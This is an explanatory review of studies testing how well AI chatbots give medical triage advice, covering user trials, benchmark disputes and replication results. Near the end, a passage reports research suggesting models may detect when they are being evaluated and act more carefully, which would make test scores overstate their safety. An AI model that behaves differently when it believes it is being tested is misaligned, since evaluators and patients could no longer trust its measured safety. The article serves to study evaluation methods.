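Participants often told the models too little. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the chats, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the first message gave only part of the information needed. Seven of those 16 users mentioned more symptoms later, either unprompted or because the model asked. One user with the gallstones scenario never told Command R+ where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came. Because the sample is small, the true share of incomplete first messages could be from about 34% to 72%.

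The models also made mistakes. Two focused their answers on a term that was not central to the case, such as "Saudi Arabia". Another recommended a partial American phone number and Australia's emergency number in the same chat. In two chats, the model first made a correct suggestion, then added wrong ones when the user gave more detail. Users could sometimes recover from such errors, as when one participant steered Llama 3 back to the right answer after it misread the symptoms of a kidney stone.

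Participants also left out correct answers that the model had already given them. The models mentioned a relevant condition in about two-thirds to three-quarters of conversations, but at most about half as many final answers included one. The models suggested 2.21 conditions per conversation on average, and only 34.0% of those suggestions were correct. Of the conditions that participants then named, 38.7% were correct, so they would have done almost as well by picking from the model's suggestions at random.

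Some participants had little basis for choosing. Several mainly asked yes-or-no questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which gave the model little opportunity to suggest anything else. One participant explained a decision by saying the AI "seemed pretty confident". Another withheld a symptom and later used it to test the model's suggestions, which is a sensible check but means the first suggestions are made without that information.

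People can use a chatbot without noticing that it failed to help them. After the trial, the GPT-4o group was more willing than the control group to recommend chatbots to friends and family for medical purposes, even though it had done no better at choosing care and had done worse at naming conditions.

### Two messages about the same headache

Two participants with the brain-haemorrhage scenario sent GPT-4o very similar messages describing a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. GPT-4o advised one of them to lie down in a dark room and correctly advised the other to seek emergency care.

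Bean and colleagues present this as an extreme case of inconsistency, but only the person who got the correct advice had said that the headache came on suddenly. A sudden, severe headache is the classic warning sign of bleeding around the brain, so that message warranted a more urgent response from GPT-4o.

GPT-4o had no good reason to reassure the other person. A stiff neck and sensitivity to light can also be signs of meningitis, which was on the doctors' list for this scenario. A doctor who heard those symptoms would have asked how quickly the headache began. GPT-4o's main failure was therefore to give advice without asking this, because a patient wouldn't know to mention it unprompted.

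Chance may have played a part too. Language models generate replies partly at random, so the same message can produce different advice each time. Measuring how much the word "suddenly" mattered would require sending each message many times and comparing the replies. Symptom checkers can also give different advice on the same case when different people enter it, but those with a fixed list of questions are likely to include one about when a headache started.

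### Why exam scores and simulated patients did not predict the result

Developers often test a model's medical knowledge with questions from licensing exams. Bean and colleagues took 236 such questions about the conditions in their scenarios from MedQA, a widely used set. For each model and scenario, they compared the model's exam score with its users' score. The exam score was higher in all 30 comparisons for naming conditions and in 26 of 30 for choosing a course of action. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the exam questions while its users scored below 20%.

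The exam scores were also largely unrelated to which scenarios people found hard. Exam questions supply the relevant facts, so they cannot measure what a user will leave out or misjudge. Some scenarios also had very few matching questions, with only six on tinnitus and ten on brain haemorrhage, which probably weakened the relationship further.

The researchers then replaced the participants with GPT-4o. They gave it each scenario, told it to act as a patient with no medical knowledge, and had it consult one of the three models before answering the same two questions. These simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of 300 conversations and chose the right course of action in 57.3%. The models working alone named a relevant condition more often but were no better at choosing the right course of action.

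The simulated patients were also far more uniform than real people. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten simulated patients chose the right course of action or none did. When simulated patients did ten points better on one scenario than another, real participants did only two to three points better in choosing care, and no better in naming conditions. So a developer could not have used the simulation to find the scenarios where real people would go wrong. One likely reason is that every simulated patient was the same model with the same instructions, whereas the participants differed in what they noticed, what they asked and whom they believed.

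### Acted symptoms and older models

The Oxford trial used written scenarios instead of participants' own illnesses to avoid putting anyone at risk, and it paid participants £2.25 each. People with a real headache might try harder, and could answer follow-up questions from experience. On the other hand, the scenarios listed every relevant symptom, and participants could have copied them into the chat. A patient at home has to notice the symptoms first, possibly while in pain or frightened. Results in real use could therefore be better or worse than in the trial.

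The objection that participants were acting affects the comparison with the control group less, because the control group was acting too. It would still matter if real stakes improved people's use of a chatbot more than their use of a search engine. This is possible because only the chatbot can ask them questions.

Diary studies avoid the problem of acting because they follow patients who are really seeking care. In *More than Decision Support* (2026), patients recorded which language models they consulted, why, and how the advice differed from what a doctor told them. Such records show how people use chatbots alongside real appointments, but not whether the advice was correct or what the patients would have done without it.

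A more serious objection is that the models tested are now old. According to OPB's *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn* (2026), OpenAI said that an earlier study, apparently the Oxford trial, had used an older version of ChatGPT and that the company had since addressed some of the concerns. In July 2026, OpenAI said that GPT-5.5 Instant, then available to free users, had become much better at asking for relevant context and recognising when someone may need urgent care, two of the weaknesses the trial exposed. The company based this claim on its own evaluations, including scenarios that doctors helped to write, and did not report a trial of what users decided.

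Better medical knowledge could have raised the Oxford scores for choosing care, since the three models often got that wrong on their own. It could hardly have helped with naming conditions, where they already scored 95% on their own. To improve users' scores there, a newer model would have to get more information from them or present its suggestions more clearly.

The control group is also out of date. Search engines made only limited use of AI summaries in the autumn of 2024, but someone who searches for their symptoms now may read a language model's answer before reaching the NHS website. A repeat of the trial would therefore partly compare one language model with another.

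ChatGPT's advice also did not improve people's choices in the German trial by Kopka and colleagues, so the finding does not rest on the Oxford trial alone. But the German trial was even older, so the objection about old models applies to it too.

### Models that ask before they answer

The largest later trial involved people with real symptoms. Between June 2025 and April 2026, Google offered American Fitbit users a research chatbot running on its Gemini 2.0 Flash model, and 13,917 of them completed a conversation. Breda and colleagues randomly assigned each person to one of five versions. In one, the user led the conversation, much as with an ordinary chatbot. Two worked through the questions that doctors learn to ask, such as where the symptom is, when it began, how severe it is and what makes it better or worse. The other two chose their own questions.

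Every version listed possible diagnoses, and the researchers counted a list as correct if its first five included the diagnosis participants said a healthcare provider had given them. All four question-asking versions were significantly more accurate than the user-led one, by an average of 28%. The two that used doctors' standard questions were correct in 77.5% of cases, compared with 72.1% for the two that chose their own questions, a difference that could be due to chance.

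This is good evidence that asking questions first helps a model reach the right diagnosis. It also fits the Oxford transcripts closely. The standard questions cover the location, severity and frequency of pain, which the user with the gallstones scenario left out. They also cover the onset of symptoms, and a question about that would have revealed that the headache came on suddenly.

The size of the benefit is less certain. Google's own researchers ran the trial, which enrolled about 40,000 people. Roughly a third completed a conversation, and only 1,228 reported a diagnosis. If confused or impatient people were more likely to abandon the longer interviews, the question-asking versions would look better than they were. Some participants had also received their diagnosis before they started and may have described their condition in more revealing terms, which would raise the accuracy of all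 five versions.

Breda and colleagues also gave transcripts of 517 conversations to independent doctors, whose lists of possible diagnoses were less accurate than the chatbot's. This shows that the model was good at interpreting an interview, but not that it would beat a doctor who conducted one, since these doctors could not question the patients.

Ordinary chatbots may ask far fewer questions than the versions that did best. *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025) describes a Google experiment that used people's own health questions to compare a standard model with one designed to seek context. The standard model asked no questions in 90.1% of its first replies, while the context-seeking model asked a clarifying question in 87.7%. People found the context-seeking model more helpful and better tailored to them, but had no clear preference about which to use next time. A developer who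 judged the models by which one users would choose again might therefore see little reason to switch, even if asking questions made the advice more accurate.

### Patients before a clinic appointment

A smaller study in Boston used newer models and had access to patients' medical records. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026), 100 patients talked to AMIE, a Google system, up to five days before an urgent appointment at a primary care clinic. AMIE ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro and later on the faster Gemini 2.5 Flash. It asked about the patient's symptoms, summarised them so that the patient could correct any mistakes, and only then suggested possible diagnoses.

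Eight weeks after the appointments, three doctors who had not seen AMIE's suggestions determined each patient's final diagnosis from the records. AMIE had listed that diagnosis, or something very close, for 88 of the 98 patients who attended (90%, exact 95% confidence interval 82% to 95%). The diagnosis was among the first three suggestions for 75% and at the top for 56%. The list could contain up to seven conditions, so a patient who read it still had to judge which mattered.

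The study provides less evidence about people at home. Clinic staff had already decided that none of the patients needed emergency care, and the researchers excluded pregnant women and anyone with a mental health complaint. Patients had to use a computer rather than a phone. A doctor watched every conversation by video and corrected any errors with the patient afterwards. None of the 100 conversations met the criteria for being stopped, but with a sample that size the true rate could still be as high as 3.6%. The study also had no comparison group without AMIE.

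### Whether the gap has closed

In both Google studies, the researchers scored the chatbot's list of diagnoses, which corresponds to the middle stage of the Oxford trial, where a model mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of conversations. The question-asking versions of Google's Fitbit chatbot were right slightly more often, and AMIE considerably more often. However, their lists were longer than the two or so suggestions in a typical Oxford chat, and the patients were different. Even so, the first loss, in which the model never receives the facts it needs, has probably shrunk for systems built to ask questions.

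Neither study measured the second loss, the larger of the two in the Oxford trial. If better questions had led the Oxford models to mention a relevant condition in 95% of chats, matching their rate when working alone, and participants had passed on the same share of correct suggestions as before, at most about 48% of final answers would have included a relevant condition. That is roughly the control group's rate, so asking questions would have removed the chatbots' disadvantage against a web search without giving them an advantage. The result could be better if a well-informed model also made fewer wrong suggestions, because people would have less to sort through.

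Flashman argues in *The weakest link in AI health advice is the patient–AI model conversation* that the public needs to be taught how to use these tools, and asks whether the NHS should help. It would be easy to advise people to mention when a symptom started and how bad it is, but none of these trials tested whether people follow such advice when they are ill, or whether it helps them choose among a model's suggestions.

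Breda and colleagues could have measured the second loss by asking participants, after the conversation, what they thought was wrong and what they planned to do about it. They had already randomised the participants and arranged to contact many of them again two weeks later. Adding those two questions and a control group without a chatbot would have shown whether the more accurate lists led to better decisions.

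## Whether the model or the test fails: the ChatGPT Health dispute

Researchers in the Oxford trial could trace some wrong decisions to how people and chatbots communicated. The Mount Sinai test of ChatGPT Health involved no members of the public, so the failures in it must come from the product, the test or both. News reports mostly repeated one result, that the product under-triaged 51.6% of emergencies.

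### How the researchers produced 960 answers

Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues ran the main test for *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026) on 9–11 January 2026, starting two days after the product's launch. They wrote two versions of each of 30 clinical scenarios, one with only symptoms and history and one that added measurements such as blood tests and vital signs. Three physicians on the team used published guidelines to set the correct urgency level for each of the 60 vignettes. They accepted one level for half the vignettes and either of two neighbouring levels for the rest.

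The researchers then made 16 variants of each vignette by changing four details: whether the patient was Black, whether the patient was a man or a woman, whether a friend or relative had played down the symptoms, and whether something such as a lack of insurance made care hard to get. They entered each of the 960 prompts in a new conversation and asked for a short explanation, a letter from A to D and a confidence percentage.

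The table covers the 30 vignettes with a single accepted answer.

| Correct advice | Vignettes | Responses | Right | Not urgent enough | Too urgent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay at home | 8 | 128 | 35% | – | 65% |
| See a doctor within weeks | 8 | 128 | 93% | 6% | 1% |
| See a doctor within 24–48 hours | 10 | 160 | 77% | 1% | 22% |
| Go to the emergency department now | 4 | 64 | 48% | 52% | – |

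ChatGPT Health did best on cases in the middle of the urgency scale. It was overcautious in most cases suited to self-care, and in about 95% of them when the prompt contained no measurements. Its stated confidence averaged 79% for right answers and 76% for wrong ones, so a user could not have relied on that confidence to spot a mistake.

### Four vignettes behind the 51.6%

The 51.6% is 33 of the 64 responses to the four vignettes in the table's last row. Two vignettes described an asthma attack and two diabetic ketoacidosis (DKA), a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood that mostly affects people with type 1 diabetes. Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 failures. ChatGPT Health under-triaged 13 of the 16 asthma variants with measurements and 15 of the 16 without them. For DKA, it under-triaged 5 of the 16 variants with laboratory results and none of the 16 without them. In all 33 failures,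 it advised seeing a doctor within 24–48 hours.

The asthma patient had been wheezing for 12 hours despite using a rescue inhaler four times. One version of the case also included raised carbon dioxide in the blood, which the researchers regard as a sign of approaching respiratory failure. ChatGPT Health sometimes pointed out the warning signs but then reassured the patient, for example by noting that they could still speak in full sentences. In one failed DKA answer, it named the condition correctly but still chose the 24–48 hour option.

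One reviewer questioned whether four vignettes could support the study's main claim, according to the peer review of *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*. In response, the researchers tested four textbook emergencies (stroke, severe allergic reaction, bacterial meningitis and a tear in the aorta) on 27 January, possibly on a different version of the product. ChatGPT Health got all 128 responses right. Across these four illnesses plus asthma and diabetic ketoacidosis, it under-triaged in 33 of 192 responses, or 17%. The rate was 88% for asthma and 16% for diabetic ketoacidosis. The overall result depends heavily on which emergencies the researchers chose, and they did not choose them to match the emergencies users have.

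Girish Nadkarni, the study's senior author, told OPB that the product struggled with cases involving an "element of time", meaning that it recognised dramatic emergencies but not illnesses that were still getting worse. This explanation is plausible, but the study included only two such illnesses, and ChatGPT Health handled one much better than the other.

The result also depends on which answers the physicians counted as acceptable. For 24 vignettes, they accepted either the emergency department or a doctor within 24–48 hours. These included cases of appendicitis and bleeding in the upper gut, for which a stricter panel might have accepted only the emergency department. ChatGPT Health's answers to the 24 vignettes were acceptable 99.5% of the time, but this doesn't show how often it recommended the emergency department.

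### Why 16 variants are not 16 cases

Asking about the same asthma attack 16 times, with small changes to the patient, mostly tests one judgement repeatedly. The same reviewer argued that the product had not really been stress-tested 960 times, because the variations had barely affected the output. If all 16 variants of a vignette always received the same answer, the last 15 would reveal nothing more about how the product handles emergencies.

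Statisticians estimate how many independent answers a clustered sample is worth with the formula

effective number = n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

where n is the number of answers, m is the number of variants per vignette, and ρ measures how alike the answers to one vignette are, from 0 (no more alike than answers to different vignettes) to 1 (identical). The failure counts for the four emergency vignettes were 13, 15, 5 and 0 out of 16, which gives a ρ of about 0.62. The 64 answers are therefore worth about six independent ones.

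If the 64 answers had been independent, the 95% confidence interval for the under-triage rate would be 39% to 64%. With three failures in six answers, it is 12% to 88%. Even that range is too narrow as an estimate for emergencies in general, because the calculation counts the two versions of each illness as separate cases.

*Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues, 2026) allowed for this problem. It tested 15 chatbots on 112 psychiatric vignettes, and they under-triaged emergencies in 23 of 415 responses, or 5.5%. Treating those responses as independent would give a 95% interval of about 4% to 8%. The reported interval, which accounts for related cases and repeated use of the same chatbots, was 1.8% to 15.9%.

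Variants are still useful for testing whether changing only one detail about a patient changes the advice.

### Race, gender and a friend's remark

None of the patient details had a detectable effect on under-triage in the clear-cut urgent cases. The rate was 14.3% for white patients and 17.0% for Black patients, and by coincidence the same two figures applied to men and women. Few failures occurred, so these results are weak evidence that the product treats everyone equally. For example, four of the five failures on DKA with laboratory results involved Black patients. With eight variants for each race, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 28% of the time.

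A reassuring remark from a friend or relative affected ChatGPT Health's advice, but only in the cases with two acceptable answers. ChatGPT Health departed from its original advice in 8 of 240 responses without such a remark (3.3%) and in 32 of 240 with one (13.3%). The published odds ratio of 11.7, which compares responses to the same case, makes the effect sound larger than this ten-percentage-point difference.

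Ramaswamy and colleagues report that most of the changes were towards less urgent care, but the majority was narrow, at 21 of 40. Eight of the changes happened without any remark, so at least 11 of the 32 that followed a reassuring remark must have been towards more urgent care. The remark clearly made the advice less stable, but there is only weak evidence that it made the advice less urgent.

Only three of the 480 responses in these cases advised less urgent care than the least urgent option the physicians accepted. This is limited reassurance, because if a remark had changed the advice for a patient with appendicitis from going to the emergency department to seeing a doctor two days later, that would not have counted as a failure.

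### Alerts about suicide

ChatGPT Health could show a banner with a link to a crisis line when someone mentioned suicidal thoughts. In the main test, the banner appeared for all 16 variants of one patient's message when it contained only symptoms, but for none when it also included normal laboratory results. After a reviewer asked for more cases, the researchers expanded the test to seven scenarios with 14 vignettes. The banner appeared in 41 of 224 responses, and never for ten of the vignettes.

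The counts don't support as strong a claim as Nadkarni made in Mount Sinai's press release, where he said the alerts were inverted relative to risk, appearing more reliably for lower-risk patients than for those who said how they intended to hurt themselves. The alert appeared in 16 of 96 responses (17%) when the patient had a method in mind and in 25 of 128 (20%) when they did not, and 23 of those 25 came from a single scenario. The patients with a method in mind had fleeting thoughts of using it, which is less than the "specific plans" described in the press release.

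The alerts were still dangerously erratic, since the banner's appearance depended on whether someone mentioned a normal blood test rather than on their risk of suicide. The forced-choice format probably doesn't explain this, because the banner was separate from the lettered answer and the instructions were the same whether or not it appeared.

### The reply in March

Fraile Navarro, Magrabi and Coiera published their reply within three weeks of the study and have since expanded it with a fourth author. The expanded version, *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues, 2026), reports the original experiment and a larger one.

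In the original experiment, five models triaged 17 scenarios. They chose the right urgency in 63.6% of responses under exam-style instructions and 70.1% when they answered patient-style messages in their own words. The difference was much larger for one asthma case, run 25 times per model in each format. When the models had to choose a letter, Gemini 3.1 Pro never recommended emergency care, GPT-5.2 did so 16% of the time and Gemini 3 Flash 24%. In free text, all three recommended it every time. Two Claude models recommended it every time in both formats.

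The researchers also tried some of the other restrictions one at a time on this case and a DKA case. Telling the models to use only the information given, to ask no questions or to keep the explanation short did not lower their scores, so the letter seems to have caused the drop.

This shows that forced choice can hide advice a model would otherwise give, but the researchers did not test ChatGPT Health, so it can't show that forced choice caused that product's failures. The experiment also has some of the weaknesses of the study the researchers criticise. They asked about the same asthma attack 25 times, so those answers cover only one case. Language models wrote the scenarios, under a physician's direction, and graded the free-text answers. About 30% of those answers were still wrong. In the comparison across all 17 scenarios, the system instructions changed along with the answer format,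 so either could have caused the improvement.

The researchers' results on Mount Sinai's own prompts further complicate their argument. GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care for all 16 variants of the asthma vignette without measurements, whereas ChatGPT Health had done so for only one. Both are OpenAI products and received the same prompts in the same format, so the format alone can't explain ChatGPT Health's failures on that vignette. GPT-5.2's advice became less urgent when the researchers removed the exam-style instructions. The forced-choice format therefore made GPT-5.2 look better on this asthma case, although it had made it look worse on another.

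On the original prompts for the DKA patient without laboratory results, Claude Opus 4.6 recommended emergency care in all eight variants with no reassuring remark from a friend or relative, but in only one of the eight with such a remark. GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care in all 16. Some models may therefore be much easier to mislead with such remarks than ChatGPT Health appeared to be, even in a clear emergency.

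### A larger replication reverses the result

By October, Fraile Navarro and colleagues had tested six models on all 60 Mount Sinai vignettes. They used the original prompts, the same prompts without the answer instructions, and versions rewritten in a patient's words. The models answered the rewritten versions either freely or with a single letter. A physician on the team checked that the rewritten messages kept the medical facts.

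This time the models did slightly worse with free text. They were right in 78.7% of free-text responses to the rewritten messages, compared with 81.8% of responses to the original prompts. They did best, at 84.4%, when they read a patient's message and answered with one letter. The researchers now say that their earlier claim that natural interaction "rescues" triage does not hold in general. They also changed the paper's title, in which they had attributed the failures to the format, from "not model capability" to "not only model capability".

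The next table shows how often each emergency vignette led to advice to go to the emergency department. It gives two numbers where the two language models that graded the free-text answers disagreed.

| Sent to the emergency department | ChatGPT Health, original prompt | Six models, original prompt | Six models, patient's words, free text | Six models, patient's words, one letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
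| Asthma with measurements | 3 of 16 | 12 of 12 | 7 or 8 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Asthma, symptoms only | 1 of 16 | 4 of 12 | 0 of 12 | 2 of 12 |
| DKA with laboratory results | 11 of 16 | 12 of 12 | 12 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| DKA, symptoms only | 16 of 16 | 12 of 12 | 3 or 6 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Under-triage overall | 52% | 17% | 50% | 21% |

The six models appear to have done much better than ChatGPT Health on the original prompts, but they were tested on only one variant of each vignette, in which the patient was a white man and the prompt included no reassuring remark or obstacle to care. ChatGPT Health had recommended the emergency department for that variant in three of the four vignettes. A fair comparison would test every model on all 16 variants.

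The under-triage rate rose from 21% to 50% when the models answered the same messages in free text instead of with a single letter. Most of the missed emergencies in free text were less alarming than the rate suggests. The models typically told the DKA patient to check their glucose and ketones immediately, be seen that day, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or they could not test. Mount Sinai's scale has no option for same-day care, so the graders had to choose between "now" and "within 24–48 hours", and they chose the second.

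Some of ChatGPT Health's own failures may have a similar cause. In one failed answer about asthma, it wrote that the patient's condition was unstable and needed prompt treatment, then selected the 24–48 hour option. A person reading that answer would have received conflicting advice. The forced choice made the conflict visible, but ChatGPT Health still chose an option that let the patient wait two days.

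The physician who audited the replication rated 20 of 23 sampled answers safe, and did not agree that the patients in the asthma cases had to go to the emergency department. This is one team member's opinion, on a sample weighted towards difficult answers. Still, experts disagree about urgency more than Mount Sinai's reference answers suggest. The three Mount Sinai physicians agreed almost perfectly (a kappa of 0.90), whereas the 50 clinicians who rated the psychiatric vignettes for Weilnhammer and colleagues agreed only moderately (0.50). Psychiatric cases may be harder to judge, and the Mount Sinai physicians also worked from guidelines that one of them had collected.

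The replication's emergency rates are based on the same four vignettes as the 51.6%. The difference between 50% and 21% comes almost entirely from two of them, the asthma vignette with measurements and the DKA vignette without them. This difference shows that the format can change a score a great deal, but with a different set of emergencies it might change the score less, or even in the opposite direction.

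### What the answer format changes

In *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?*, Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues (2026) looked for the effect of format inside three smaller models whose weights are public. Answering in free text instead of choosing a letter raised one model's accuracy by 17 percentage points and lowered that of the other two by 10 and 7 points, though the 7-point drop could easily be chance.

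The researchers then trained a simple classifier to identify emergencies from a model's internal activity. It was almost perfectly accurate on activity recorded while the model processed the patient's description, whether or not a multiple-choice question followed. It was less accurate on activity from just before the model chose a letter. This suggests that the format affects how a model picks an answer more than how it processes the case. The evidence is indirect, because a classifier can find information that the model doesn't use. ChatGPT Health may also work differently from these small models.

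Forcing chatbots to choose from fixed options doesn't always make them miss emergencies. In the psychiatric test by Weilnhammer and colleagues, the 15 chatbots recognised 94.4% of emergencies when they had to choose one of four levels and 96.2% when they could answer in a sentence. In both formats, nearly all their mistakes were overcautious. Three of the researchers work for Microsoft, which makes a competing health assistant, but the test included no Microsoft chatbots.

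### Whether 51.6% is a lower bound

Ramaswamy and colleagues at Mount Sinai call 51.6% a probable lower bound because real users supply worse information. Fraile Navarro and colleagues think it is unknown whether results in real use would be better or worse than in the test. Ramaswamy and colleagues came close to accepting this during peer review. They told one reviewer that the results were "potentially optimistic" and that the direction and size of any difference needed direct testing, but the manuscript they submitted with that reply kept the stronger claim.

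In the researchers' own results, ChatGPT Health was right in 77.9% of responses when the prompt included measurements and 54.6% when it did not, but most of the additional errors were overcautious. In the emergency cases, it under-triaged the patient in 56% of responses with measurements and 47% without. For diabetic ketoacidosis, leaving out the laboratory results eliminated the under-triage. The researchers suspect that normal readings elsewhere in those results had led the product to underestimate the urgency.

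In the replication, by contrast, models answering in free text were more likely to under-triage patients when given only symptoms. The effect of missing information therefore depends on the illness and the format, and probably on the model.

Even if vague messages always made under-triage more likely, 51.6% would not be a lower bound for users in general. Someone who describes the signs of a stroke badly might still get the right advice, and the rate across all users depends on how many have that kind of emergency. The study supports the narrower conclusion that ChatGPT Health can make serious errors, whatever the overall rate. Five times in 16, it was given laboratory results pointing to DKA and advised a visit to a doctor within two days.

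### Whether a conversation would correct the errors

OpenAI told Medical Economics that ChatGPT Health is built for conversations in which patients answer follow-up questions, not for giving a single recommendation from one prompt. This is a fair criticism of the test, but it is a good defence of the product only if ChatGPT Health asks the relevant questions.

In *CARE-Bench*, Hua, Na and Ayubcha (2026) tested how 11 models respond when a patient has not yet given enough information. They rebuilt 500 cases from medical dialogues and similar sources, revealing each patient's details in up to three stages. At every stage a model wrote a free-text reply, and GPT-5.5 classified the reply by what it told the patient to do. The researchers scored the models on 269 stages held back for testing.

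When the right next step was to ask for more information, only 19.0% of the models' replies did so. A short instruction to be brief, safe and action-oriented raised this to 33.5%. The most common mistake was to recommend a non-urgent appointment too early.

Some of those replies probably contained questions. When told only that someone felt dizzy, ChatGPT gave self-care advice, a long list of reasons to call an ambulance, and possible causes, then ended with several questions. Hua and colleagues object that a dizzy person would struggle to find the next step in such a reply. In the Mount Sinai replication, 37% of free-text answers asked the patient a question, and 60% made the advice depend on facts the model did not have. Current models often indicate what information they lack, but they tend to give advice before getting it.

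*CARE-Bench* also tests whether under-triage disappears once models can recommend same-day care, which counts as urgent on its scale. Without special instructions, the models failed to recommend urgent care in 27% of the urgent cases on average. The rate ranged from 6% for two models to 86% for one designed for medicine, and was 16% for GPT-5.5. The individual rates are imprecise because there were only 51 urgent stages, and a limit on reply length may have cut off some advice. Still, several models missed urgent cases although they faced no forced choice and could recommend same-day care.

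None of these tests included a real conversation. *CARE-Bench* sent each model everything the patient had said so far as a single message, without the model's earlier replies. Fraile Navarro and colleagues propose writing the patient's answers in advance, so that a model's questions about glucose or breathing get fixed replies before it gives its final advice. They call this the most important experiment still missing, including from their own work. It would show whether models that now give conditional advice in a first reply give the right advice in a second.

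### Later versions and recognising a test

The Mount Sinai researchers said in February that they would keep testing updated versions of ChatGPT Health. By early December 2026, neither a retest nor a formal reply to their critics seems to have appeared. According to the study's log, the product ran on a version of GPT-5 mini, so the results come from a model that is now old.

Weilnhammer and colleagues report that OpenEvidence, an AI tool aimed mainly at clinicians, under-triaged 12.5% of the emergencies when tested on the same cases. It made no such errors when the prompts included measurements and under-triaged 25% when they did not. ChatGPT Health had done slightly worse with measurements than without them. The contrast may mean little because each result rests on four vignettes, but it is another reason not to treat 51.6% as typical of AI health tools.

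Missed emergencies have also been found outside the Mount Sinai vignettes. *Safety Audit of a Large Language Model for Lay Self-Triage*, which used symptom descriptions in Japanese, found that a general-purpose model repeatedly failed to recommend urgent enough action for dangerous symptoms. The problem persisted when the researchers reduced the randomness in the model's answers, so chance alone does not explain it.

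A model might also behave differently if it detects that it is being tested. Fraile Navarro and colleagues cite 2025 research which reported that language models often detect when they are being evaluated. A message that asks for one letter and a confidence percentage looks much more like an exam than a worried person's question. If a model is more careful during tests, its score will make it look safer than it is. If it treats the case as a puzzle with one expected answer, its score could overstate or understate its safety. Neither the Mount Sinai study nor the replication measured whether the models detected the test, so the effect on their advice is unknown.

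## Which lessons carry over to testing general-purpose models

The disputes over the Oxford and Mount Sinai studies repeat earlier arguments among researchers about skin apps and symptom checkers. Most of the rules from those arguments apply to chatbots unchanged, because they concern the people who use a tool or the statistics of rare diseases. Two rules need adapting, because a chatbot will answer a message that lacks vital facts and its developer can change it overnight. The old error rates are the hardest to carry over, since current general-purpose models are far more capable than the apps tested then.

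### Rules that apply to any tool

Advice depends on the information users enter, so researchers have to let the intended users enter it during testing, especially with chatbots, which have no fixed questionnaire. Ranji calls performance in real-world triage the "litmus test" for diagnostic AI aimed at patients. Having another model play the patient costs less, but in the Oxford trial it didn't reveal where real people would go wrong. Researchers should also record what people decide to do after the conversation.

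Test results should also include cases that end without a usable answer. Skin-app studies often excluded photographs that the app couldn't evaluate. A chatbot seldom returns an error message, but people give up on long conversations, and some replies list so many possibilities that the reader can't tell what to do. Suppose 100 people with an emergency start a conversation, 20 give up before getting any advice, and the model correctly sends 76 of the other 80 to hospital. Its accuracy is 95% among completed conversations but 76% among everyone who asked for help.

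A developer can nearly eliminate missed emergencies by making a model send more people to hospital, just as lowering a skin app's cut-off makes it catch more cancers. Researchers therefore have to report under-triage and over-triage together, for the same version of the model. Otherwise a company could quote the under-triage rate from a version that sends many people to hospital and the over-triage rate from one that sends few.

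Researchers also have to account for how rare emergencies are among users. Suppose a model recognises 95% of emergencies and wrongly sends 10% of other people to hospital. If half the test cases are emergencies, about 90% of its hospital referrals are correct. If one user in 100 has an emergency, only about 9% are correct. Outside researchers can't observe the true proportion of emergencies among a chatbot's users, so they should report results for several plausible proportions.

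Average results can hide failures in a small group, whether people send text or photographs. Skin tone still matters when people upload pictures, while age, language and reading ability may matter more for written messages. The Mount Sinai researchers tested for racial bias by changing only the patient's stated race in a message. This can show whether stated race changes a model's response, but not whether the model understands people who describe the same symptom in different words. To test that, researchers need messages written by people from each group.

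### Incomplete messages and unannounced updates

A skin app can refuse to rate a blurred photograph. A message to a chatbot can be similarly inadequate if it omits a decisive fact, such as how suddenly a headache began, but the chatbot will usually answer anyway, and the user can't tell that anything was missing. Lin concludes in *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short* that chatbots need to get much better at asking for facts that patients may not know are relevant.

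Failed photographs are easy to count because the app reports them. The equivalent in a chatbot is a description that lacks a necessary fact, and researchers can count these failures only by leaving the fact out themselves. They could take a case with a clear answer, remove the fact that makes it urgent, and supply that fact only if the model asks. For each conversation, they would record whether the model asked and whether its final advice was right.

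A model that sends someone with a sudden headache to hospital without asking how quickly it came on is safe in that case, but it will probably over-triage people whose headache came on slowly. Each incomplete case therefore needs to be paired with a benign one that has the same opening message but a reassuring answer to the question, so that only a model that asks can reliably get both right.

Updates are also harder to track than they were with apps. App stores list version numbers, though researchers often failed to report them. People using a chatbot may not know which model answered them, and the developer can change the model or its hidden instructions without telling anyone. For example, OpenAI released GPT-5.3 Instant after Fraile Navarro and colleagues had collected the main data for their March experiment, so they added it as a separate check, which did not change their overall result.

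They also had to test the models through the interface companies offer to programmers, because ChatGPT Health wasn't available in their region. Programmers can often keep using one version of a model, while a consumer product adds its own instructions. It may also draw on earlier conversations, so two people who type the same message can get different advice.

A chatbot test therefore covers one product, with particular settings, on a particular date. Researchers should record the product, the date and the settings, including whether memory was on, and publish the full replies so that others can rescore them.

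### Whether the old error rates still apply

There is a good case for ignoring the old error rates. A skin app trained only on photographs of moles has no category for a wart. A general-purpose model is trained on text and images covering most diseases, and it can ask whether a mark has changed or tell the user that a photograph isn't enough. Even the 2024 models in the Oxford trial named a relevant condition in 95% of cases when given all the facts, whereas symptom checkers listed the right diagnosis first in at most 38% of cases in the studies that Wallace and colleagues reviewed. The two measures differ, but the gap is too large to dismiss.

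One reason to take the old error rates seriously is that much of the error had little to do with how capable the software was. A single photograph still can't show that a mole has changed, and images of cancer on dark skin remain scarce. False alarms would also stay common even with a much better model. If its sensitivity and specificity for skin cancer were both 95%, and 0.5% of the lesions people photographed were cancers, only about 9% of its alarms would be correct. That is far better than the 2% calculated earlier for SkinVision, but specificity would have to reach about 99.5% for half the alarms to be correct.

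An old app's error rate is a poor estimate of a current model's, but a more capable model may still make the same kinds of errors. Errors in recognizing conditions have probably fallen a great deal, while errors in communication have probably fallen less because they also depend on the user. Researchers can measure the two separately by testing a model both alone and with users, as the Oxford trial did. If the model does well alone but badly with users, further gains in medical knowledge will help little.

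### How HealthBench grades a conversation

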